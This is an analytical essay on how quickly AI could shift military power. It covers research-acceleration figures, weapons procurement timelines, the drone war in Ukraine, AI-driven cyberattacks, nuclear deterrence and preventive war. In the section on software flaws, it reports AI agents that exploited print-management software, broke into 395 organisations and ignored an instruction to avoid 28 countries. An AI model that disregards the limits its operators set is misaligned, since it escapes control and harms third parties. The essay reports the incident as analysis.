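Before a new military capability matters in a war, researchers have to develop the technology, a government has to buy equipment based on it, and soldiers have to learn to use that equipment. There are some measurements for each stage, but no single measure of how fast weapons are improving. Making research ten times as fast would do little to change the balance of power if the later stages took as long as before.

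### The argument for a research explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century of progress in a decade on how much faster AI research effort is growing than human research effort. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. In early 2025 they estimated that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that a unit of computing power could do about ten times as much work of a given quality as it could a year earlier. Together, these trends would let the world run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

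At those rates, AI adds almost nothing to total research effort until shortly before it matches human effort, and then quickly far exceeds it. The table shows this, with human and AI effort both set to 1 in the year they are equal.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before parity | 0.92 | 0.002 | 0.93 |
| One year before | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 2 |
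| One year after | 1.04 | 25 | 26 |
| Two years after | 1.08 | 625 | 626 |

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first and people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year, to produce a century of progress in a decade. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs by the time AI reaches parity, and AI effort then grows only fivefold a year. Even at that rate, it would grow ten-million-fold in ten years, enough in their model for more than three centuries of progress.

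The model includes only the thinking part of research. Real research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to handle it, and some experiments take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these limits would slow progress, but argue that AI could choose experiments far more carefully, get more out of old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. To be cautious, they assume that these obstacles multiply the research effort needed by ten, and they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

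They also reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could sustain it even if particle physics stood still. This reply works less well for weapons, because most of them need progress in several fields at once. A century of progress in algorithms would help a navy interpret what its sonar picks up, but would do much less to improve its hulls, engines and microphones. The tenfold allowance for physical obstacles is also an assumption, and may be far too small for something like a new submarine.

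### What AI companies report about their own research

If AI is starting to accelerate research, AI research is the first place to look, because most of the work happens on computers and the companies doing it have the best models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.) In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed without human help 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

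The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent, but notes that the mix of tasks had changed, so the rise may partly reflect researchers learning what to delegate. The agents' performance remains uneven across tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at three-quarters of the coding tasks involved in running finished models. In its September account, OpenAI named computing power and the tasks that prove hardest to automate as likely bottlenecks. Those tasks take up more of people's time as agents do the rest.

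Most of these figures count activity. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure results at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors.)

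Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, adds that a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded.

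A doubling is a large effect, but it is much smaller than the tenfold acceleration in the compressed-century argument. It also looks modest given how much time agents were working. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different companies. But if agents were already working three hours for every human hour, either an agent's hour was worth much less than a person's or other limits reduced what the extra effort could achieve. Both the value of an agent's hour and those limits could change quickly.

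Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though the situation may have changed within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely.

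Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to 13 of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

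This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from the later stages of training. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's own loss curve, also stresses that loss leaves those stages out. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of capability show no comparable break. METR hypothesizes that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

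The sudden fall may also have a fairly ordinary cause. Forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. That kind of catch-up would end once the backlog of research was used up. But The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited the company's coding agent with helping to find key pretraining ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, so AI may have contributed to the most recent part of the fall.

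None of this measures weapons research. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) comes closest, by counting discoveries in several fields. It found that the discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply, and that mathematics had accelerated somewhat even before OpenAI's large release of new results in October. Optimisations, meaning better solutions to problems with a measurable score, showed no dramatic change. The count covers only public discoveries, and a government that made a breakthrough in submarine detection would be unlikely to announce it.

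### Why organisations may set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much of this evidence but expect slower effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

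*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, explains that a new method is of little use until somebody builds a product around it and organisations rearrange their work to suit the product. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work. Pruet and colleagues use the same comparison and suggest that governments may still be at the single-motor stage. Adoption is usually even slower where mistakes can kill people, because organisations discover many failures only by using the system.

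Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan therefore want to reform institutions to make them more adaptable, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Cyberattack is a checkable task, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, often within seconds. AI learns best from that kind of feedback. Strategy is more open-ended, because a war plan can't be tested that way until there is a war, and the enemy will have changed something by then. If the argument is right, AI should therefore improve rapidly at cyberattack and more slowly at strategy. METR's count fits the prediction about cyberattack.

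But the argument is weaker for attackers than for society as a whole. A hospital needs AI to work reliably across thousands of cases, while a cyber unit can discard failed attempts and needs only one success against one target. A government losing a war may also accept risks that no hospital would. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI from their 2025 essay, partly because so much about it is secret.

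### Buying weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. In June 2025 it found that major programmes were expected to take almost twelve years on average from their formal start to their first usable equipment. A year earlier it had found that programmes that had already delivered took eleven years on average, about three more than planned. These figures exclude the time spent on research before a programme formally starts.

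The Columbia-class missile submarine programme is slower than average. It formally began in 2011, and the first boat is running at least a year behind its contract date of 2027. If military research sped up tenfold on the day a twelve-year programme began, the weapon would reach its first unit 120 years behind the state of knowledge, measured at the old pace of research. Engineers can change a design along the way, but such changes are a common cause of delay.

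Better software does not always get around this. The F-35 fighter relies on software for many of its capabilities, and for a year from July 2023 the Pentagon refused to accept new aircraft because the latest upgrade was not ready. In 2025 the GAO expected the wider modernisation to finish in 2031 at the earliest, five years late. The upgrade needed new processors as well as new code, and engineers have to test every change because a fault could cause a crash.

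Expanding the output of an existing design can take years too. In January 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin agreed to increase production of the newest Patriot interceptor from about 600 to 2,000 a year over seven years. To do this, the company and its suppliers needed long-term orders, factory space and skilled workers, not a scientific discovery.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this obstacle to weaken eventually. If robots could do most skilled manual work, they could build factories that built more robots, and industry would expand without needing more human workers. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first robots. In the early years of a research explosion, knowledge could therefore advance faster than any country's ability to manufacture.

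The Pentagon can also buy small weapons faster than large ones, though less quickly than it hopes. In August 2023 it promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme, and it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. But it showed an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone in July 2025 and had a squadron of them in the Middle East five months later, in December. By then it had had good reason to want such a drone for more than three years, since Russia began using Shaheds in Ukraine in September 2022.

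### Learning to use them

After a weapon is delivered, it still has to be fielded, which means putting it into service with trained units, supplies and a way of using it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on new technology at the Pentagon, studied this step in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that who gains from a military invention depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it well.

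Expensive inventions that fit existing habits tend to favour rich established powers, while cheap ones that require a new way of working can favour newcomers, because old, successful organisations have more to unlearn. Horowitz gives the example of suicide bombing, which costs very little. Newer militant groups copied it from one another, but long-established ones such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a new way of working. Britain completed the first with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan worked out how to fight with several carriers together, and very few navies have managed it since.

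AI is costly to develop, but private companies pay most of that cost, and the finished software is cheap to copy. If Horowitz is right, organisation should therefore matter more than money in deciding which armed forces benefit. Senior officials interviewed by Pruet and colleagues also often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared the armed forces to a person sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut.

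ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* gives his reasons in more detail. Rivals replace companies that fail to adapt, but the US Navy has no domestic rival to replace it. Each service favours its own kind of warfare, and none specialises in cyber operations, so cyber loses out when the Pentagon allocates money and promotions. Officers also tend to ask how AI could help them do their current jobs better. Danzig's interviewer Teddy Collins, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, recalled officials who said they fully understood AI's importance and then predicted that it might speed up one process by 30 per cent in eighteen months.

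Danzig wants more technical experts in senior posts. He also wants strong civilian leaders to work with reform-minded officers, because he thinks officers cannot move money between the services on their own. His remedies could take years. They suggest that two countries with equally good AI might gain very different amounts from it, which would make a rival's strength even harder to judge from outside.

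### Weapons and countermeasures in Ukraine

War removes many of the peacetime delays, and the fighting in Ukraine provides unusually well-dated examples of how long an advantage lasts. The intervals in the table are approximate because armies rarely announce the day a weapon or countermeasure starts to work.

| New weapon or tactic | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| American Excalibur shells, guided by satellite signals | Russian jamming, by August 2023 at the latest | Six weeks to several months |
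| Ukrainian sea drones, first large raid on Sevastopol, October 2022 | Russia moves most of its larger warships east, by October 2023 | 12 months |
| Russian jamming of a US-made glide bomb, early 2024 | Upgraded bomb ready for delivery, March 2025 | About 12 months |
| Russian drones steered through fibre-optic cable, from about August 2024 | Ukrainian equivalents in quantity, early 2025 | About 6 months |
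| Russian long-range drones fly too high for machine guns, early 2025 | Ukrainian interceptor drones in large numbers, late 2025 | 6 to 9 months |

The shortest interval is the time Russia took to make Excalibur shells ineffective, but its length is also the most uncertain. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, and 6 per cent did six weeks later. Ukrainian assessments that the Washington Post obtained describe a slower fall, over several months of 2023. In both accounts, Russia defeated an expensive weapon within a year by adjusting its jammers. Engineers needed about as long to fix the similar weakness in the glide bomb.

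Fibre-optic drones show why the contest between drones and defences has no obvious end. A drone that trails a thin cable has no radio link to jam, so the jammers that had protected vehicles for two years could not stop it. Both armies then hung nets over their supply roads. Optical fibre is a commercial product, and workshops near the front could fit it to drones they were already building, so none of this needed a scientific breakthrough.

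Ukraine also benefited from organisational changes. It created a separate military branch for drones in 2024 and later let units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment in an online market. Soldiers could then drop a drone that had stopped working and order a different one without waiting for a new ministry requirement. Ukraine's output grew from roughly 800,000 drones in 2023 to more than two million in 2024. This fits Horowitz's view that a force with less invested in old methods can gain more from a cheap invention.

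Cheap weapons can destroy expensive ones that are slow to replace. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones, smuggled into Russia in lorries, to attack bombers at several air bases. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed around ten. Some of the aircraft were types that Russia no longer builds. Ukraine said the operation took a year and a half to prepare. The drones were quick to make, but moving them thousands of kilometres and placing them near the bases was slow.

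Rapid innovation has not produced rapid shifts in the war in Ukraine. In 2025, after more than a year of fibre-optic drones and many other innovations, Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory. Each side copied or countered its opponent's inventions before the opponent could exploit them on a large scale. In bargaining models of war, the danger comes from a large change in a state's chance of winning. Rapid innovation produces such a change only if one side stays several steps ahead. Other states may usually adapt more slowly than Russia and Ukraine, whose armies have had years of daily practice and a strong incentive to learn.

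### Finding flaws in software

Cyber operations need almost no manufacturing. An outsider can write code, called an exploit, that takes advantage of a flaw in a widely used program to make it do something its owner does not want. Copying a finished exploit costs nothing, so a flaw can be used very soon after it is discovered.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that began on 31 August 2026, when one person set a few hundred AI agents to work on print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting from nothing. The next morning they broke into eleven organisations in 26 seconds, and eventually 395 in 48 countries. They ran on a cheap model that anyone can download. They also ignored an instruction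 to avoid 28 countries, which is a bad sign for any government hoping to keep such an attack limited. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that published the account, invests in security companies, but the count of victims came from GreyNoise, which monitors attacks.

Defenders traditionally keep a newly discovered flaw secret until a fix is ready. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, reports that a programmer's AI agents could find a flaw after he told them only roughly what it concerned. If a rumour is enough for agents to find a flaw, secrecy protects users for a much shorter time. In October, according to Ezra and Zhang, two serious flaws in the web language PHP leaked early, and attackers were trying to exploit them about twelve hours before the fix was available.

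AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them, but organisations are hurrying to repair the flaws it finds, and hurried repairs can break things. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried repairs of flaws found by AI, but Microsoft said its own outage had nothing to do with AI.

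Such outages could be dangerous in a crisis even if no enemy caused them. A government that loses part of its intelligence system while watching a rival's forces may not know for hours whether the outage is an accident or the start of an attack.

Armies have the same kind of problem as schools, though they are harder targets. In 2018 the GAO reported that testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly every major American weapon they examined. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and took full control within a day. In another, the programme had fixed only one of twenty weaknesses testers had reported earlier. If AI can now find such weaknesses in days while repairs still go through the ordinary upgrade process, some large weapons may become less reliable much faster than their owners can fix them.

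Hackers have usually needed far longer to cause a lasting physical effect than to break into a network. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer found that Russian hackers prepared for about a year and a half before cutting off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015, and for more than two years before doing so again in 2016. The first blackout lasted around six hours and the second about one. The hackers had to find a way in and learn how a particular control system behaved without anyone noticing. AI should shorten some of that work, but the agents that overran 395 organisations in 2026 didn't have to do any of it, so their speed is poor evidence of how fast attacks on a well-guarded military network would be.

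In the ChinaTalk interview, Danzig calls the advantage of moving first in this field "significant but perishable". A country that gets the best tools early can repair its own systems, or hide a way into a rival's, before the rival can do either. The lead then shrinks as others get similar tools. American planners saw their nuclear superiority around 1950 the same way, and some concluded that it was best to use it soon. A cyber lead could last months instead of years, leaving less time to act on it and to discuss whether acting would be wise.

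### What could shift in months

The table gives rough estimates, based on these cases, of how quickly a state could substantially change what its forces can do.

| Capability | Time for a large change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into ordinary computer networks | Days to weeks | How fast defenders repair flaws |
| Disabling a specific, well-guarded system | Months to two years | Getting in and learning how it works |
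| Software that analyses intelligence or helps plan operations | Months for the software, often years for its users | Access to secret data, and officers' habits |
| Small drones and jamming, in wartime | Six weeks to a year | Parts, training and the enemy's response |
| Larger stocks of existing missiles | Several years | Factories and skilled workers |
| New aircraft, submarines and large missiles | A decade or more | Design, testing and construction |

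The estimate for analysis and planning software is the least certain. Updating a model takes much less time than persuading commanders to rely on it, and there is little public evidence of how much they already do. Still, this software may be the fastest way for AI to change a large force, because better analysis can make existing ships, satellites and missiles more useful without any rebuilding. For example, a navy could search thousands of hours of old sonar recordings again with each new model.

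Over the next few years, states are therefore likely to have forces built mostly from equipment designed in the 2010s or earlier, while the software they use and the software attacking them change every few months. A country that depends on a small number of large weapons would be vulnerable to a discovery that let an enemy find or disable them through software alone. The enemy might need only a software update to use the discovery, while the country would need a decade or more to build replacements.

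## Whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence or provoke a preventive attack

Better software might help an enemy find large weapons, the most important of which are missile submarines and mobile launchers. If AI exposed them, second-strike forces would no longer be secure, and the main restraint on war between nuclear powers would weaken. According to an essay in Lawfare, winning the race to build AGI will not let a country rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives AGI. If deterrence does not survive, every country is in danger whoever wins, because states will take large risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

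Nobody has built the weapons in question, so the evidence consists of expert arguments. These depend heavily on how fast each expert assumes AI will improve and rivals will respond.

### The case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the boldest claim, that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering significant casualties. He argues that better sensors and analysis would find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of only months might be decisive if AI improved quickly enough.

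Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead can matter this much. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, the coalition barely matched it in numbers, and the Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in. He notes that attackers would normally need three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender. Yet only 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the tank losses were just as one-sided. He credits fairly ordinary improvements, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust storms. If those were enough, he reasons, a state with superintelligence would not need godlike weapons to win as easily.

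The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*, that coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War were so low because advanced weapons met an enemy that made serious mistakes. Many Iraqi units piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand revealed their positions and did not stop American shells. They also failed to post lookouts far enough forward to give warning. Flat, open desert made these mistakes especially dangerous. Biddle used computer simulations to rerun one tank battle, 73 Easting, under different conditions. American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis prepared their positions properly, and also when the Americans lacked their best equipment. He also pointed out that Marines who fought in older tanks lost very few of them.

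If Biddle is right, the Gulf War is a poor guide to how a competent nuclear power would fare. For more than sixty years, navies have trained submarine crews to hide, and the ocean is a much better place to hide than a desert. A nuclear power also needs a much smaller share of its forces to survive. Iraq could not have won with 1 per cent of its tanks, but 1 per cent of a large nuclear arsenal could destroy several cities. But Biddle studied technology gaps of a few decades at most, and a wider one might defeat even skilled defenders. A war in which a well-trained, well-hidden army collapsed as fast as Iraq's would count against his view.

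Aschenbrenner's other example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. More than half were slow drones. Even at that rate, three out of 300 nuclear warheads would have got through.

His argument depends on superintelligence arriving soon, discoveries becoming working sensors, drones and factories within a year or two, and the rival neither catching up nor attacking in the meantime. He undermines part of this himself by warning that American laboratories are so insecure that China could steal the crucial algorithms or a finished model, which would shrink the lead his argument requires. His forecast would also look much weaker if navies still lost track of their own submarines in exercises after several years of AI-accelerated research on detection.

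### Why a first strike would be a gamble

James Fearon, whose bargaining models explain why states fail to avoid wars, doubts that AGI will undo nuclear deterrence. He argues in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, an attacker would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence.

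A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to work at nearly the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chances of success. The defender could lower those chances by adding decoys, moving forces at random and disconnecting control systems from outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, he notes, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, where enemy navies could not follow.

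Missile defence has a similar problem, because even if it worked perfectly, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel very long distances, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, went through each part of a nuclear force separately and reached much the same conclusion.

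| Part of the force | How AI might help an attacker | What the defender has on its side |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar | Vast, noisy oceans, and decoys that play recordings of submarines |
| Mobile launchers | Sort satellite images quickly and shrink the area to bomb | Nets over roads, dummy vehicles and faster driving |
| Command networks | Break in and delay orders | Backup systems, bunkers 700 metres deep and standing plans to retaliate |
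| Missiles in flight | Predict their paths and pick out real warheads | Cheap decoys, large salvoes and unexpected directions |

Many of these countermeasures are old and cheap, so a country behind in AI could still use them. Destroying a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch missiles if its leaders were dead.

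Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems and the hardest to judge. An attacker could not test its code on the real networks, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would also risk discovery by keeping hidden access to those networks.

A first strike would have to destroy nearly every warhead to succeed. Destroying 95 per cent of 300 warheads would still leave 15. The table shows how the number left changes with the chance of destroying each warhead, if every warhead is a separate target.

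| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving, out of 300 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 30 | Practically zero |
| 95 per cent | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 99 per cent | 3 | 5 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.3 | 74 per cent |

Real warheads can be destroyed or missed in groups. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200, and a single flaw in an AI system might make it miss every launcher of a certain type. For any given average share of warheads destroyed, linked failures make both complete success and disaster more likely. In the extreme case, an average of 95 per cent could mean a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 300 warheads and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none, leaving all of them available for retaliation. A leader who could not test the system would not know which kind of risk it carried. Lalwani asks whether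 a president told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it.

However, a surviving warhead might not reach its target. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a lone missile, but that a barrage would overwhelm them. If 15 warheads survived a first strike and the defences stopped four out of five, three would land. Fearon mostly treats first strikes and missile defence as separate problems, which understates their combined effect. This is probably the weakest part of the case that deterrence will hold.

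Specialists disagree about whether three would be few enough. Most academic experts think a few nuclear explosions would be so terrible that an advantage short of complete success means little. American governments have long held that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, and that forces able to limit the damage are worth having. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, stresses that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours, and warns that a large AI lead could weaken the restraint created by fear of retaliation. The Cuban missile crisis is some evidence for the academic view, because Kennedy chose a blockade over an attack on the island despite having far more warheads than Khrushchev.

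AI may also help a state hide its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. Geist also argues that no computer could solve some of the problems involved in finding every weapon at once, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

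Fearon's argument depends on defenders noticing a new threat and responding in time. He also sets aside extreme possibilities, such as an AI that could control the minds of enemy commanders, against which he sees no defence. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Better evidence against Fearon would come from a navy that could track its own quietest submarines continuously during exercises, despite decoys and every other trick their crews could think of, but the navy would almost certainly keep that ability secret.

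Even if Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence mainly protects nuclear powers from invasion and from demands that threaten their vital interests. He accepts that the first country to make good military use of AGI might seize less vital territory, and he discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground while sensors and weapons improve.

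### Temporary gaps

Most of these reassurances assume that the defender has time to respond. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that it may not if AI improves from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, a window of vulnerability opens.

Countries have had smaller, temporary advantages against a rival's nuclear forces before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to Winter-Levy, this never enabled the United States to destroy the whole Soviet force at once.

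Suppose a state needs six months to respond to each discovery that exposes its forces. If such a discovery comes once every five years, the state is vulnerable a tenth of the time. If discoveries come ten times as often and the response still takes six months, it is vulnerable all the time. The state might be able to deploy nets and dummy launchers in less than six months, but building a quieter submarine would take much longer.

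An attacker also needs time to adapt, which makes a brief advantage harder to use. It must test a new method as well as it can, rewrite its war plans and persuade political leaders to stake their country on it. Winter-Levy expects these steps to lag well behind the technology. If a government needs a year to trust a new way of finding missiles, a six-month advantage will end before it acts. Very rapid change could therefore create many brief advantages that no government is confident enough to use.

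Winter-Levy also observes that some breakthroughs would be nearly invisible. Filling an ocean with sensors would alert a rival, but better analysis of data that the United States already collects might not. A rival unaware of a breakthrough could not respond to it but would also have no new reason to panic, so the danger would come mainly from the state that made it, at least until the secret leaked.

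States could make war more likely by trying to protect their forces. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its commanders may authorise them to launch nuclear weapons themselves, which makes retaliation more certain but also an unauthorised launch easier. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect deterrence to survive, but they regard an arms race of this kind as dangerous in itself.

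### Could fear alone cause a war?

Leaders might attack a rival's AI programme while deterrence is still secure because they believe AI will soon make it insecure. This is the same commitment problem, except that the shift in power is forecast rather than known. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it. An attack could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or researchers, using anything from missiles to untraceable sabotage.

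Leaders would launch such an attack only if they had a motive and concluded that force would work. Mueller thinks China may meet neither condition. It might be happy to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and count on putting them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would then be counterproductive. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that governments will take more than a few years to absorb it, so a sudden arrival would weaken his case.

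In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined the political pressures for preventive war in three scenarios. They assumed continued rapid progress towards AGI without judging whether this was technically realistic. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

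Burdette and Demelash's ordering makes some sense. A state with a monopoly would already have the new weapons and would know what it stood to lose, while a lagging state would have to attack a stronger rival because of a forecast. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it had a nuclear monopoly, even though some of its officers wanted to do so before the monopoly ended. Burdette and Demelash's low probability estimate is hard to disprove, because it is compatible with either peace or a single war. A serious attack by a lagging state before anyone had AGI would at least count against their ordering.

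Beliefs about AI could raise these low odds. The newsletter Import AI summarises one answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It suggests that experts who persuade governments to take advanced AI seriously may also give them a reason to attack. Exercises offer a little support for this. In a RAND scenario called "Two Moonshots", Smith and colleagues found that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

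Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a preventive war is likely. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think leaders might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if there were clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis in Taiwan into a war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

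The protection that comes from disbelief may already be fading. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though he may have been thinking more of markets than of weapons. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. It also predicts that China will follow American progress closely through espionage, so this doubt could disappear quickly if the evidence changed.

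A limited strike on AI development would be hard to carry out. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have suggested that rivals could deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. But according to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. AI development also has no obvious point at which to attack. Iran's nuclear programme, by contrast, had fewer important sites and a recognisable threshold in weapons-grade uranium, and its attackers were much stronger than Iran.

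Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for the United States racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, a rival that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues similarly object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war.

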